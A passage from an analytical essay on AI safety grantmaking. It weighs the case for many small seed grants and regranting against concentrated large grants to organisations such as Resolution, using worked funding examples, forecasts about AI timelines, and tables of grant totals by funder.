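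Manifund also plans to ask employees of AI companies to fund part of their own regranting budgets. Many of its best regrantors have worked at these companies, and Manifund says that until recently they had the judgement but no spare money. Manifund will handle the contracts and payments, and act as the charity that receives the funds. Anyone with at least $50,000 to give in 2026 can also join as a self-funded regrantor. This is ordinary giving with administrative help, since no separate donor is delegating the decision. Regrantors who fund only part of their budgets still direct some of other donors' money, and contributing their own gives them a personal reason not to waste it.

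### What governs the spread

The Long-Term Future Fund's process was closer to regranting in practice than on paper. Its grants were supposed to satisfy several people, while a regrantor has to satisfy only the staff who screen the grant. But by 2023 the fund had so many applications per manager that most had a single evaluator, with Bergal as a second reader. Ozzie Gooen, who had served on the fund, still preferred averaging votes and working in a team. Austin Chen of Manifund replied that teamwork has drawbacks, and leaned toward moving faster on grants below about $20,000.

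The larger difference is in who gets considered. The Long-Term Future Fund had one form for everybody, and the fund read applications from strangers, though sometimes slowly. Regrantors look first among people they know. Anyone can post a project on Manifund's site, but no regrantor has to read it. Regranting will probably find unknown people who work near a regrantor and miss equally good ones who don't.

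A fund with a common pool can also pay for a whole project more easily. A regrantor with $50,000 can't pay for a $100,000 project alone, and has to find others who agree. For example, Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, backed the group that became the research organization Timaeus, and two other regrantors added money partly because of his endorsement. A fourth regrantor brought the total to $143,200. In 2025, five regrantors gave a total of $365,000 to Forethought, which studies how to manage a transition to AI far more capable than people. Nanda, who had asked it to apply, gave $200,000 of that.

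Projects on Manifund also state a minimum funding amount, and staff generally approve a grant only once pledges have reached it. This protects against useless partial funding better than anything in Lightcone Commons' published rules. It works only if applicants name an honest minimum, and those who badly want funding may be tempted to name a low one. Nobody at Manifund is responsible for raising the rest of the money a project would need to grow.

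Conflicts of interest are harder to manage under regranting because regrantors often get their knowledge from personal ties. Hubinger knew that Jesse Hoogland, a co-founder of Timaeus, was good because he had mentored Hoogland in a training program for alignment researchers. Richardson, a Manifund staff member who looked back at past grants in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, calls this the "sweet spot for regranting" because donors could not have known it themselves. A cautious committee might have asked Hubinger to stay out of the decision.

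Under a draft policy from EA Funds, a Long-Term Future Fund manager with a close friend, partner, housemate or close colleague among the applicants would tell the chair and normally take no part in the discussion or vote, though colleagues could still ask that manager for information. If nobody else could judge the application properly, the fund would try to pass it to another good grantmaker, and as a last resort could let the conflicted manager evaluate it. This was a real problem in such a small field, because often only one or two managers knew enough about a project to assess it, and they were also the most likely to know the applicant.

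Regrantors have more freedom. The FTX Future Fund let them fund people they knew as long as they disclosed any conflict of interest, though it could still refuse the grant. Manifund lets regrantors fund some projects they advise or are otherwise involved in, after a stricter check, but generally doesn't let them pay their own salaries.

Manifund's choice of regrantors has also drawn criticism. In 2023 a commenter objected that Rachel Weinberg, who was building the site and is married to Chen, had received a $50,000 budget despite having little grantmaking experience. Chen replied that he and Weinberg each had a budget so they could test the site as users, and invited people to judge her grants on their merits. People can do so because Manifund publishes every grant, but only after it has given out the budget.

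### Part-timers and professionals

One objection to both designs is that the full-time grantmakers some organizations employ have more practice and more time to check things. Manifund replies that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional's last $100,000. A newcomer can fund the one or two best things they know of, while a professional with a large budget has already funded the best options and is now funding weaker ones. The Long-Term Future Fund's examples support the claim about large budgets, since its managers expected the grants they would add with $10 million to be much weaker than those they would make with $100,000.

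But the newcomer's favorite project must be one the professional would have missed or refused. If the professional would have funded it anyway, the newcomer's money only frees up $100,000 for the next project down the professional's list. Manifund is aware of this and asks regrantors to look for small, fast, local grants to people the large funders haven't heard of. The FTX Future Fund estimated that most of its regrants were new to its staff, which is some evidence that regrantors can find such projects.

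Professional grantmakers have the clearest advantage in routine work. Bergal accepted much of the blame for the fund's delays, and thought part-time managers with another job and no boss found it hard to meet deadlines. Another former manager wanted to hire people with more time, even if they had less expertise, and had come to distrust a system in which busy people moved money mostly within their own social circles. EA Funds chose a full-time team for the Long-Term Future Fund's successor, hoping to answer applicants quickly and reliably.

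In *Closing the LTFF*, Parikh agrees that small grants benefit from staff with dedicated time, but doubts that full-time grantmaking is a good way to develop deep views about the field. The fund had relied on people who spent most of their week doing the kind of work they hoped to fund. Manifund similarly argues that some experts' own research is too valuable for them to leave it for a foundation job.

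A funder can have full-time staff answer emails, check applicants and send the money, while working researchers decide what is worth funding. Manifund already divides the work roughly this way.

Its argument about the first $100,000 also supports having many people choose grants, which is different from having many people receive them. Thirty regrantors could each give their entire $100,000 to one excellent project they know of, or split it into ten grants of $10,000, and the argument gives no reason to prefer the smaller grants.

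## The case that many small grants seed agendas which later reach scale

The main advocates of small grants, EA Funds and Manifund, argue that nobody can tell in advance which agendas will work, so funders should try many cheaply and then spend much more on the few that do well. They add that a first grant gets people to start projects they would not otherwise have attempted, that open applications turn up ideas no funder would have requested, and that a few great successes make up for many failures.

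### Trying many agendas and scaling a few

The field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving, made part of this argument in 2016, when it was called Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who led it then, wrote that the best projects would probably meet skepticism at first and have little clear evidence behind them. He would rather see individuals pursue ideas that excite them, with the better ideas gaining support as they show results, than see everyone agree beforehand on what to pursue.

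A hypothetical example shows how this can be worthwhile. Suppose a funder has $10 million and 20 agendas to choose from, and knows that exactly 2 are good but not which ones. An agenda yields 100 units of value if it is good and gets at least $2 million, and nothing otherwise.

The funder could pick five agendas at random and give each $2 million. On average, the five would include half a good agenda (5 × 2/20) and so yield 50 units, but more than half the time they would yield nothing.

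The funder could instead give each of the 20 agendas a $100,000 seed grant, for a total of $2 million, and then give $2 million each to the four that look best. If the early results show which agendas are good, the funder scales both good ones and gets 200 units. If the results are uninformative, the four are random picks and yield 40 units on average.

Let *p* be the share of scaled agendas that are good. The seeded plan yields 4 × 100 × *p*, which exceeds 50 when *p* is above 12.5%. Picking at random gives a *p* of 10%. In general, if seeds use a fraction *f* of the budget, the share of good agendas among the later picks must be more than 1/(1 − *f*) times the share among direct picks (1.25 times here).

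That is a low bar, and fairly unreliable seed grants can meet it. Suppose a good agenda looks promising after its seed grant 70% of the time, and a bad one 20% of the time. If the funder scales four agendas, taking promising ones first, about 28% of them will be good and the plan will yield about 110 units on average. But if good agendas look promising 50% of the time and bad ones 40%, only about 12% of the scaled agendas will be good, and picking five at random would yield slightly more.

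Seeding widely also helps. If the funder seeds only ten agendas and gambles any leftover money on the other ten, the average is about 135 units, even when the seed grants reveal everything about the agendas they fund.

The seeded plan does better in this example even though the small grants produce only information and no useful research. But the example compares it with a funder who picks at random, and real funders know something about the agendas they choose. If 30% of an experienced funder's direct picks were good, five of them would yield 150 units, and the seeded plan would need 37.5% of its four picks to be good to match that. The argument is strongest for new kinds of research, where experience helps least in choosing.

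### Getting more people to try

The 20 agendas in the example already exist, but EA Funds argued when it launched the Transformative AI Fund that early funding also affects how many people try to start something. Most would have to choose months of uncertain fundraising over a safe job or a PhD place, and a reliable source of early money makes that choice easier. EA Funds thinks the field has plenty of courses and fellowships for developing people, but far less help for those who want to start an organization.

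GovAI, an AI governance research organization, similarly believes there is more important work to do than there are organizations to do it. Its *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026) therefore offers would-be founders a one-year salaried post and $150,000 in seed funding from partner funders. This is a much bigger commitment than a $25,000 pilot grant, and it removes more of the risk for the founder.

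There is a little evidence that people respond to such offers. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) describes a two-week program for people who want to found AI safety organizations. The organizers heard in late November 2026 that they had funding, and decided to start about a week later. In the first two days they got five signups, three of them spam, but after several days of hard recruiting they had filled 30 places and were turning good people away. Nobody knows yet how many of the 30 will found an organization, or how many would have done so without the program.

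The extra founders may also be weaker than those who would have started anyway, since the most determined people often manage without help. EA Funds admits that good founders are hard to find and that money can't create them.

More attempts are valuable mainly if somebody can later tell which of them are good. Suppose that ten of the 20 agendas in the example, including one of the good ones, exist only because of seed grants. Without those ten, a funder who picked five agendas at random would still average 50 units, because the proportion of good ones is the same. But a funder who learns from seed grants which agendas are good would get 200 units with the extra ten and 100 without them.

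### Projects nobody asked for

Many early-stage funders start with a view of what should exist and then look for someone to build it. EA Funds says this works well for ideas somebody already knows about, but it wants to take applications from anyone at any time to find "projects nobody thought to ask for." It expects a meaningful share of its best grants to go to projects it would not have known to solicit.

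Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invites founders to take on critical problems "that no one owns." This can attract people who would never have thought of the problems themselves. But a funder that starts from a list of problems will tend to miss researchers who have noticed one that isn't on the list.

Manifund relies less on application forms. When it announced its 2025 program, it pointed out that regrantors can approach somebody who hasn't applied anywhere and offer money they know they have. Manifund also argues that any one grantmaker's contacts, location and expertise limit what that person can notice, so a program finds more by adding people than by asking the same few to look harder. It may eventually search more systematically, for example by building a database of everyone in AI safety and having language models suggest who should apply.

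Small grants matter here because a foundation would rarely risk $2 million on a stranger with an unfamiliar idea, but a fund might risk $25,000. Neither open applications nor a regrantor's search requires grants to be small. A large foundation could, for example, take applications from anyone and give a few applicants $2 million each.

### A few large successes

EA Funds expects most of its early-stage grants to achieve little or nothing, and an "occasional home run" to make up for the rest. It suggests that donors who don't accept this may want to give elsewhere.

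Karnofsky's essay for Open Philanthropy compares two $1 million grants. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths, while the other has a 90% chance of doing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both have the same expected value, so a funder who cares only about expected value should be indifferent between them, and should prefer the riskier grant if success would prevent more than 5,000 deaths.

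Karnofsky's historical examples include the Rockefeller Foundation, which paid for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick, who funded early work on the contraceptive pill. He acknowledged that such stories leave out the failures, but argued that he had not drawn them from a huge pool, since these donors would probably all have been on a fairly short list of the most prominent philanthropists interested in their issues.

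These stories support taking risks, but funders can also take risks with large grants. By the account Karnofsky cites, McCormick alone funded crucial early research on the pill, which is closer to making one large grant than many small ones. Dividing $1 million into twenty grants of $50,000 is justified only if each small grant has, on average, more than a twentieth of the large grant's chance of leading to a success of the same size. That is plausible if the main difficulty is finding the right person, but much less so if the work needs a team from the start.

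When successes are this rare, it is hard to tell from a fund's record whether its grants were good. If each grant has a 1% chance of a huge success, a fund that makes 100 of them has a 37% chance of getting none. Manifund plans to give more money to regrantors who have done well, which would let it learn who is good at finding agendas. But if one in twenty grants succeeds, a regrantor of average skill who makes ten has a 40% chance of at least one success, so Manifund will sometimes give more money to regrantors who were only lucky.

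Manifund argues that because so much of the value comes from rare successes, "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program." A single success could be worth more than everything a program has spent, but the program deserves credit only to the extent that the success would not have happened otherwise. Manifund's leading example is Timaeus, which later joined Resolution. If Manifund had not funded the group, another early funder might have done so a few months later.

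Karnofsky and Manifund both compare this kind of giving to investing in startups. An important difference is that an investor who backs a winner gets money to put into the next batch of companies, while a grantmaker gets no money back and has to persuade donors again, even when the value of the successful grants makes up for the failures. Manifund (2026) would like to fix this with impact markets, in which a charity's early funders could sell their share of the credit for its results to later funders.

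### What the seed has to reveal, and to whom

In the worked example, the seeded plan is worthwhile only if $100,000 is enough to identify a good agenda. Larger seed grants should reveal more about each agenda, but they leave less money for scaling.

| Size of each seed | Cost of 20 seeds | Agendas scaled at $2 million each | Share that must be good to beat random picking | Highest possible yield |
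|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $2 million | 4 | 12.5% | 200 |
| $200,000 | $4 million | 3 | 16.7% | 200 |
| $300,000 | $6 million | 2 | 25% | 200 |
| $400,000 | $8 million | 1 | 50% | 100 |

Manifund describes the usual seed grant from its regrantors as $5,000 to $50,000. A grant of that size can show whether someone finishes what they start and whether a first experiment works, but it is less likely to show what an agenda would produce with six researchers and an engineer. If an agenda's results follow an S-shaped curve as funding grows, a good agenda and a bad one may look much the same at $50,000, and the funder will be choosing between researchers rather than agendas. That can still be useful, since good researchers often move on from a poor first idea.

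A regrantor may learn more from a small grant than a distant foundation would. Manifund says its regrantors form closer relationships with grantees and can give them feedback and introductions, while staff at larger funders each handle hundreds of grants and are often too busy to do this. A mentor who talks to a researcher every week can see promise that would not show up in a final report.

The regrantor then has to pass that knowledge to somebody with more money. In the example, one funder pays for both stages and sees all the results, but in AI safety a different organization usually pays for the second stage. If that organization overlooks half the good agendas, the best possible result falls from 200 units to 100.

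Manifund's regrantors publish their reasons for making grants, which can help small projects attract larger funders. Manifund gives the example of Gavin Leech's *Shallow review of AI safety 2024*, a survey of the field's research, which started with $8,000 from Neel Nanda. By Manifund's account, Austin Chen's mention of the project in a forum post led Coefficient Giving to pay for the rest. That further funding depended on the right person happening to read the post.

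The larger funder also needs to have money when the seed grants end. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost, say, 80% of their value within two years. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz have a lot of their wealth tied to AI, so a crash could leave a generation of seed grantees without follow-on funding. One person whom Chen consulted thought this might be fine, because funding could be much less valuable in that world.

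### When time is short

Trying an agenda before scaling it takes time, and some forecasters think there is little left. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point when an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

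In the worked example, suppose a direct $2 million grant takes three months to approve and hiring takes another three, so full-scale work starts after six months. On the seeded plan, the researcher waits two months for a seed grant and works for ten months on that money. The larger grant and the hiring then take another six months, so full-scale work starts after 18 months. Suppose also that a good agenda produces its 100 units evenly over its first 24 months at full scale, and that work after some deadline is useless.

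If seed grants identify the good agendas perfectly, the seeded plan beats directly funding randomly picked agendas only when the deadline is more than 22 months away. With less reliable seeds, which make 70% of good agendas and 20% of bad ones look promising, the deadline has to be about 28 months away. If the deadline is the end of 2027, about 13 months from now, direct funding yields about 15 units and the seeded plan yields none, because it won't have reached full scale.

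But nobody knows the deadline. Less than three months before their November update, the most bullish of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Suppose a funder thinks the deadline is either 13 months or five years away. Even with the less reliable seeds, the seeded plan does better on average if the chance of having five years is above about 20%, because its much larger gains in the long case outweigh losing everything in the short one. A funder who is nearly certain of the short case should put the money into agendas that are ready to grow now.

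EA Funds draws the opposite lesson from urgency. Larger grants to established organizations are possible only because someone made the first small ones, and organizations take time to build. People who have grown rich from AI companies are expected to give a great deal of money, and EA Funds wants to start new organizations now so that they are ready to use it. It cites the writer Nan Ransohoff, who argues that the next 12 to 18 months will disproportionately determine whether the field becomes big enough in time. If Lifland and colleagues are right, though, many of the organizations EA Funds seeds this winter will need to be doing useful work within a year.

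Manifund replies that early months matter more when few are left. It cites *AI 2040*, a scenario from Kokotajlo's group, as predicting that the leading AI company will be three months ahead when it fully automates its research, and concludes that helping a safety project start three months sooner is very valuable. The prediction is weaker support for this conclusion than it seems. In an interview summarized by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo describes the scenario's Plan A as a proposal, not a forecast. One company's lead over another also doesn't show how much a safety project could achieve in the same amount of time.

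The general point holds up better. In the example with fully revealing seeds and a deadline 22 months away, starting three months sooner raises the seeded plan's yield from 33 units to 58. If the deadline is five years away, starting sooner doesn't change the yield.

This is an argument for fast grants, which can also be large. But a funder can more easily approve $25,000 after one conversation, because a mistake costs little.

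Funders could also shorten the seed stage and the gap before full-scale work. If the seed stage took four months instead of ten, and a larger funder could decide in one month because it had agreed in advance what results it wanted to see, full-scale work would start after 10 months. The seeded plan with the less reliable seeds would then break even with a deadline only about 13 months away, if four months of work revealed as much as ten.

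## The case that many small grants leave work below a useful scale

Seeding works in those examples because a much larger grant soon follows the small one. Suppose no larger grant follows, and a funder has $1 million for ten agendas that each need $300,000 before they produce anything useful. If the funder gives each agenda $100,000, none of them works. Giving $300,000 each to three of them could produce three working agendas, with $100,000 left over. For a year or so, funding all ten might even look better, since ten researchers would be busy and each could report some reading, some code and perhaps a blog post.

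Other funders could bring the ten agendas up to the $300,000 threshold by adding $200,000 to each, but only if they choose the same ones. Suppose three funders have $1 million each and there are 30 agendas, all with that threshold. The table gives the average number of agendas that end up working.

| How the three funders choose | Each makes ten grants of $100,000 | Each makes three grants of $300,000 |
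|---|---|---|
| Separately and at random | about 1 | about 8 |
| Separately, but with identical tastes | 10 | 3 |
| After comparing lists | 10 | 9 |

When funders choose at random, an agenda has a 1 in 27 chance of getting all three of the small grants it needs. Full grants waste money when every funder backs the same three agendas, because each agenda is paid for three times. Small grants are therefore fairly safe when funders can see one another's plans, as in Lightcone Commons, and much riskier when each funder decides in private.

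Several people have each made part of the argument that AI safety funders are spreading money too thin, though none of them wants small grants to stop. Critics of independent research have written about isolation and short grants, while Resolution has made the fullest case for putting many researchers in one place. Coefficient Giving has applied similar reasoning in its funding decisions.

### Alone on a short grant

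Marius Hobbhahn (2023), in *There should be more AI safety orgs*, called independent research "a band-aid to a much bigger problem." Hobbhahn, who had just started the organization Apollo Research, thought independent research suited few people, because hardly anyone with a family or an established career will take the risk and many people work better in a team. If that is right, a fund that pays individuals is choosing from a narrow group, however many grants it makes.

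One reply came from a machine learning engineer who had led a team in industry and then spent a year and a half on alignment, with a small grant from the Long-Term Future Fund to help with the move. After rejections from many organizations, the engineer was "sick of trying to work entirely on my own with no colleagues" and was considering a part-time job outside the field just to have a team again. The grant had kept an experienced person in AI safety without supplying the colleagues that person needed. (The comment itself led to a good job.)

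The length of a grant matters as well as its size. The Transformative AI Fund gives its response time as six to eight weeks, according to Manifund, and warns on its application form that the wait may be longer. A researcher on a six-month grant who can't afford a gap in pay has to apply again by about the end of the fourth month. Hobbhahn points out that employers in most industries don't expect much from new staff for the first couple of months. If a researcher on a grant also needs two months to get going, they will have about two months of real work to describe in the new application.

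Short grants may affect which problems people choose. *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) argues that selection effects favor people who do easy things, whether or not those are the right things to do, and imagines two new graduates who start out on short grants or training programs. If one picks a hard problem and the other an easy one, the one with the easy problem will probably have more to show in month four. A funder that renews grants based on early results could, after a few rounds, be left with mostly easy problems, even though the grants are supposed to find strange and ambitious agendas.

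*I'm leaving AI alignment* describes a four-year attempt to become an independent alignment researcher. The writer had nine months of funding in 2019 and early 2020, later applied for more, and then decided to leave. The writer doesn't blame the funders, who may have been right. One story can't show what a longer grant would have produced.

People disagree about whether independent researchers do worse work. In the comments on *Consider giving money to people, not projects*, one reader mentions a common belief in the field that most people do worse research outside an organization. Another replies that most of the best work comes from independents and very small teams, citing Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, which then resembled teams of three or four. This reader says that organizations get steadier output from the people they hire, but that much of it is harmful because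 people who get stuck on hard problems drift into ordinary machine learning engineering.

Neither reader offers data, and the examples support funding small organizations more than making small grants. Hobbhahn suggested that funders offer new groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a year, including computing and office costs. At that rate, a team of four would cost $400,000 to $1.2 million a year, far more than a $30,000 grant.

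A better reply is that some work needs very little money to be useful. A survey of a field or a piece of software may need only one capable person and a few months' pay. John Wentworth's guide *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* makes a similar claim for theory, calling the study of alignment and agency "especially well-suited to independent research" because people don't yet know how to frame the problems, let alone solve them.

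Suppose five of the ten agendas in the opening example need only $100,000 and the other five need $300,000. Ten equal grants of $100,000 produce five working agendas, and three random grants of $300,000 produce three. A funder who knows how much each agenda needs can pay for all five cheap ones and one expensive one, and have $200,000 left. The mistake in the original example was to give every agenda the same sum regardless of need.

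Theorists may still want colleagues. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen announced plans to work on the theory of minds and agents inside Resolution with Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. They joined partly to try using AI to speed up their research, though Gillen wasn't sure how much it would help. Their move is weak evidence about where theorists do their best work, since a salaried post is attractive for many reasons.

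### Resolution's case for critical mass

Resolution, which grew partly out of Timaeus, aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Its founders don't claim to know which approach to alignment will work. They want one organization to pursue many at once because they expect the approaches to fill one another's gaps.

Their main example combines two lines of research. Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematics that some researchers use to study how AI models change during training. It might show when an intervention would most affect a model's behavior, but not what that behavior should be. Scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check directly, could specify the behavior. One proposed oversight method has AI systems debate each other, but a proof that ideal debaters would behave safely is useless if practical training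 never produces them. Singular learning theory might show whether training can produce such debaters.

Separate organizations could also find these connections, but the founders think it would take them too long. If superintelligence arrives in three years, groups that exchange ideas every six months will have six exchanges before then, while people who talk every week will have about 150. Most of those conversations will change nothing, so the real advantage is smaller than that ratio, and nobody has measured it.

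The argument also rests on costs that an organization has to pay whatever its size. AI companies may share their most advanced models only with outsiders who have strong security. If adequate security cost $2 million a year (an invented figure), a nonprofit with a budget of $1 million couldn't afford it, while one with $50 million would spend 4% of its budget on it. The engineering needed to automate research is a similar fixed cost. Resolution's founders also expect one large organization to raise money more easily than a collection of small ones, and they planned to raise at least ten times their initial $100 million to $150 million if the early work went well.

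They add that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies build the most advanced models. Even if that is true, the nonprofits' size may not be the reason. The theory could be wrong or unfinished, or the companies may not be interested.

Large groups also have to spend more time coordinating. Five people form 10 pairs who might need to talk, while 60 people form 1,770. Resolution's answer is to give a handful of research directors a lot of freedom over their own teams' research, culture and hiring. The founders say this should preserve what makes small alignment teams succeed, including their focus and how little time they spend coordinating. Their argument for a large organization therefore depends on what those teams can share.

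### Money per dollar and money per hour

A small grant can also take a funder as much checking and paperwork as a large one, or more. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Caleb Parikh recalls that many of the Long-Term Future Fund grants he was most excited about, including legally complicated grants to individuals, created disproportionate work and risk for the charity behind the fund. Over time he found himself considering only grants the charity could easily handle.

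Coefficient Giving has moved toward large commitments. Most of its grants above $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026, including more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Its staff want to "bet big from the start" when they have high conviction, though they don't think every organization should grow.

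Coefficient Giving also says that staff time is its main constraint, and this changes which grants look best. Suppose a $25,000 grant takes 10 hours to assess and does 5 units of good, while a $5 million grant takes 100 hours and does 500 units. The small grant does twice as much good per dollar, but the large one does ten times as much per hour of staff time. A funder with plenty of money and too few staff should make the large grant, while one with plenty of staff and too little money should make the small one. Coefficient Giving's preference for large grants is therefore poor evidence that large grants do more good per dollar.

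Coefficient Giving's idea of a small grant is also much bigger than that of the small funders. The lowest tier of Project Tailwind, its call for founders, runs from $200,000 to $2 million over 9 to 18 months, and founders can ask for more after three months if things go well. In its FAQ, Coefficient Giving advises people to talk to those already working on a problem before starting something new, because an existing organization may have returns to scale, expertise or scarce resources that a new one lacks. They can instead ask for money to start a team at the existing organization.

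### Hours spent applying

In July 2026 the new platform grantmaking.ai finished its first round, funded with $1 million from Anton Makiievskyi. Manifund reports that it received 581 applications and made 33 grants, which averaged $30,303. At Hobbhahn's rates for a member of a new group, the average grant would pay for one researcher for between five weeks and just under four months.

Assuming each application took five hours, applicants spent about 2,900 hours in total, or 88 hours per grant. Applicants who got nothing spent more than 2,700 of those hours. At $50 an hour, all the applicants' time was worth about $145,000, in a round that distributed $1 million. Reviewers endorsed 91 projects, so at least 58 endorsed projects got no money from the round.

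Open calls often fund only a small share of applicants. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports 42 grants from 654 applications to a program that isn't limited to AI safety. A fund for research on corrigibility (making AI systems accept correction) chose eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round.

The time spent applying depends on the number of applicants and the length of the form, so dividing the money differently wouldn't have reduced it. If grantmaking.ai had made three grants of about $333,000, the same 581 people would have spent the same 2,900 hours, and 578 of them would have got nothing. Small grants do more harm by making people apply repeatedly. *We're building grantmaking.ai* complains that people apply to five funders with slightly different forms asking the same questions. At five hours a form, someone living on six-month grants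 would fill in all five twice a year, which takes 50 hours. With a three-year grant, they would spend about 8 hours a year.

Shorter application forms save time. BlueDot Impact's Rapid Grants application takes about 15 minutes, and at that length 581 applications would take about 145 hours. But a short form puts unusual ideas at a disadvantage. *Effective Altruism Grants project update*, which covers an earlier program of small speculative grants, called multi-page proposals "unnecessarily costly" for applicants and evaluators, but acknowledged that the lack of space had hurt projects that are hard to describe briefly.

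Funders can also start with a short form and request full proposals only from the applicants they shortlist. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, received more than 800 applications in the first round of its Alignment Project and invited 101 full proposals. If a short form takes one hour and a full proposal takes 20, applicants would spend about 2,800 hours in total, compared with 16,000 if everyone wrote a full proposal. Platforms can also share forms, as when people with a proposal on Manifund could import it into the grantmaking.ai round with one click.

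### Where the people would otherwise be

Small grants make it easier for twelve researchers to pursue twelve separate agendas than to form three teams of four. If only three of them are ready to lead research, the other nine will be leading projects when they could have learned to do so faster under someone else.

That comparison assumes the teams exist and have room for more people. In 2023 Hobbhahn guessed that the field had between 2 and 20 times as many capable people as places for them, depending on how strict the standard is. He concluded that little would be lost by funding new organizations, even if more than half of them failed, because many of those people would otherwise do no safety work. He proposed more organizations, with enough money for a small group to work together for a year. One commenter had preferred expanding existing organizations until people inside them described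 how hard it was to grow. Larger groups are harder to manage and slower to change direction, and one team's bad reputation can spread to the others.

Ajeya Cotra, then the only person at Open Philanthropy focused mainly on technical safety grants, said that seed funding for new organizations often led to complications, particularly when the founders were young and inexperienced. Open Philanthropy would fund some people to retrain or study even if it wouldn't fund them to start an organization.

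By September 2026 the shortage seemed to have reversed. Coefficient Giving wrote that there were more promising projects than people to work on them. Resolution also sees a shortage of experienced researchers who could help found organizations, and admits that its own hiring may make this worse. If they are right, a grant that keeps a good researcher on a separate project has a bigger downside than it did in 2023, because several organizations would like to hire that person. EA Funds still disagrees, writing that "What's scarce is organizations."

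The case against small grants is weaker for beginners. Resolution doesn't currently plan to hire people who need a lot of mentoring, and worries that hiring senior researchers may leave beginners with fewer opportunities. Its founders would like the field to create something like postdoctoral posts for newcomers with original ideas. Resolution's grant from Coefficient Giving also includes a small regranting budget for good alignment research elsewhere.

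### When the large bet fails

A funder who concentrates money can lose all of it at once. Hobbhahn gives two examples of early Open Philanthropy bets that didn't go as hoped. OpenAI received a large starting grant and became a leading developer of the technology whose risks worried the funder. Redwood Research tried to grow fairly quickly and by 2023 had decided to shrink again. Hobbhahn still counted Redwood as mostly a success because of the researchers it had trained and some of its results. Coefficient Giving seems to agree, since it granted Redwood more than $70 million this year.

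Resolution reduces the risk by pursuing several approaches, but they share the same leader, reputation and, for now, funder. Coefficient Giving can still hold back $52 million of the $160 million, about a third, depending on how hiring goes and how much computing the work needs.

Suppose there are five approaches, each with a 20% chance of working if its organization survives, and every organization has a 30% chance of collapsing. With five separate organizations, the chance that at least one approach works is about 53%. With all five in one organization, it is about 47%, because a single collapse would end all five. The merged organization has the better odds if close contact raises each approach's chance from 20% to about 25%. That is a modest increase if Resolution's founders are right about how much the approaches have to offer one another.

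### Evidence that could separate the two views

Funders could test directly whether larger grants achieve more per dollar. In a round like grantmaking.ai's, with 91 endorsed projects and $1 million, the organizers could draw lots to give 5 projects $90,000 each and 15 projects $30,000 each, so that each group received $450,000. Two years later, researchers who didn't know the grant sizes could judge the work. If the 5 projects had together produced more than the 15, that would suggest $30,000 was too little. With so few projects, one lucky success could decide the result, so funders would have to repeat the lottery over many rounds. They would also have to record any money the projects received from elsewhere.

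Both views predict that many small projects stop, so records of why people's funding ended would also help. If an informed larger funder usually reviewed the results and declined to fund more, the seed grants did their job at low cost. Critics are right that the money was spread too thin if good work usually stopped because no larger funder looked at it, or because the grant ran out before there were results to review.

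Funders give more to the people they already think are good, which limits what we can learn from comparing large agendas with small ones. It would be better to follow the same people as their circumstances change. In a few years, somebody could compare the work of Gillen's five theorists before and after they joined Resolution. But they will also have much better AI tools by then, so it will be hard to tell how much of any improvement came from having colleagues.

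## How thinly the money is in fact spread

The dilution argument applies only to grants of a certain size, so it matters who makes such grants and how much they spend on them. The largest average grant in the table below is more than a hundred times the smallest. The figures come from EA Funds, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's lists, and Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, which lists every grant Manifund's regrantors have made. The last row combines the two Coefficient Giving funds that Manifund counts as AI safety.

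| Funder and period | Total | Grants | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund's regrantors, 2023 to mid-2026 | $5.1 million | 331 | $15,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2017 to 2026 | just under $35 million | more than 820 | $43,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | $34.33 million | 88 | $390,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 Main Round | $63.13 million | 115 | $549,000 |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | $409.3 million | 232 | $1.76 million |

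The Survival and Flourishing Fund no longer makes mainly small grants. Its first round, in late 2019, distributed $2.01 million, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, and the 2026 Main Round was more than thirty times as large. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists the grants in the 2025 round, and their median was about $240,000. Eighteen grants were below $100,000 and together made up 3% of the money, while eight grants of $1 million or more made up a third. Even researchers working under their own names got large sums, such as $230,000 for David Lorell and $202,000 for James Payor.

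The fund still makes small grants early on, through its Speculators. Of the 88 applications recommended in the 2025 round, 82 had received speculation grants before the round ended, with a median of $40,000. The biosecurity group SecureBio, for example, received $20,000 from a Speculator and $754,000 in all. This looks like seeding followed by scaling, but the RAND Corporation, an established organization, also received a speculation grant, of $490,000. The list also omits applicants who received a speculation grant but no recommendation.

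The Long-Term Future Fund, whose grants averaged $43,000, had nearly stopped making grants before it closed. It made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024, but only 20 in 2025, worth $1.16 million in total. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, had not published any grants by November 1, 2026.

The small grants in dispute add up to less than $4 million. That total counts $1.1 million in 2025 grants below $100,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, everything the Long-Term Future Fund granted that year, and about $1.5 million in regrants below $100,000 that Manifund made between April 2025 and June 2026. Coefficient Giving spends about as much on two average grants. Merging all these small grants into large ones would have given the field perhaps two more well-funded organizations. BlueDot Impact has since added more money for small grants, and these totals don't measure the researchers'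 time that small grants take up.

### Gaps in the records

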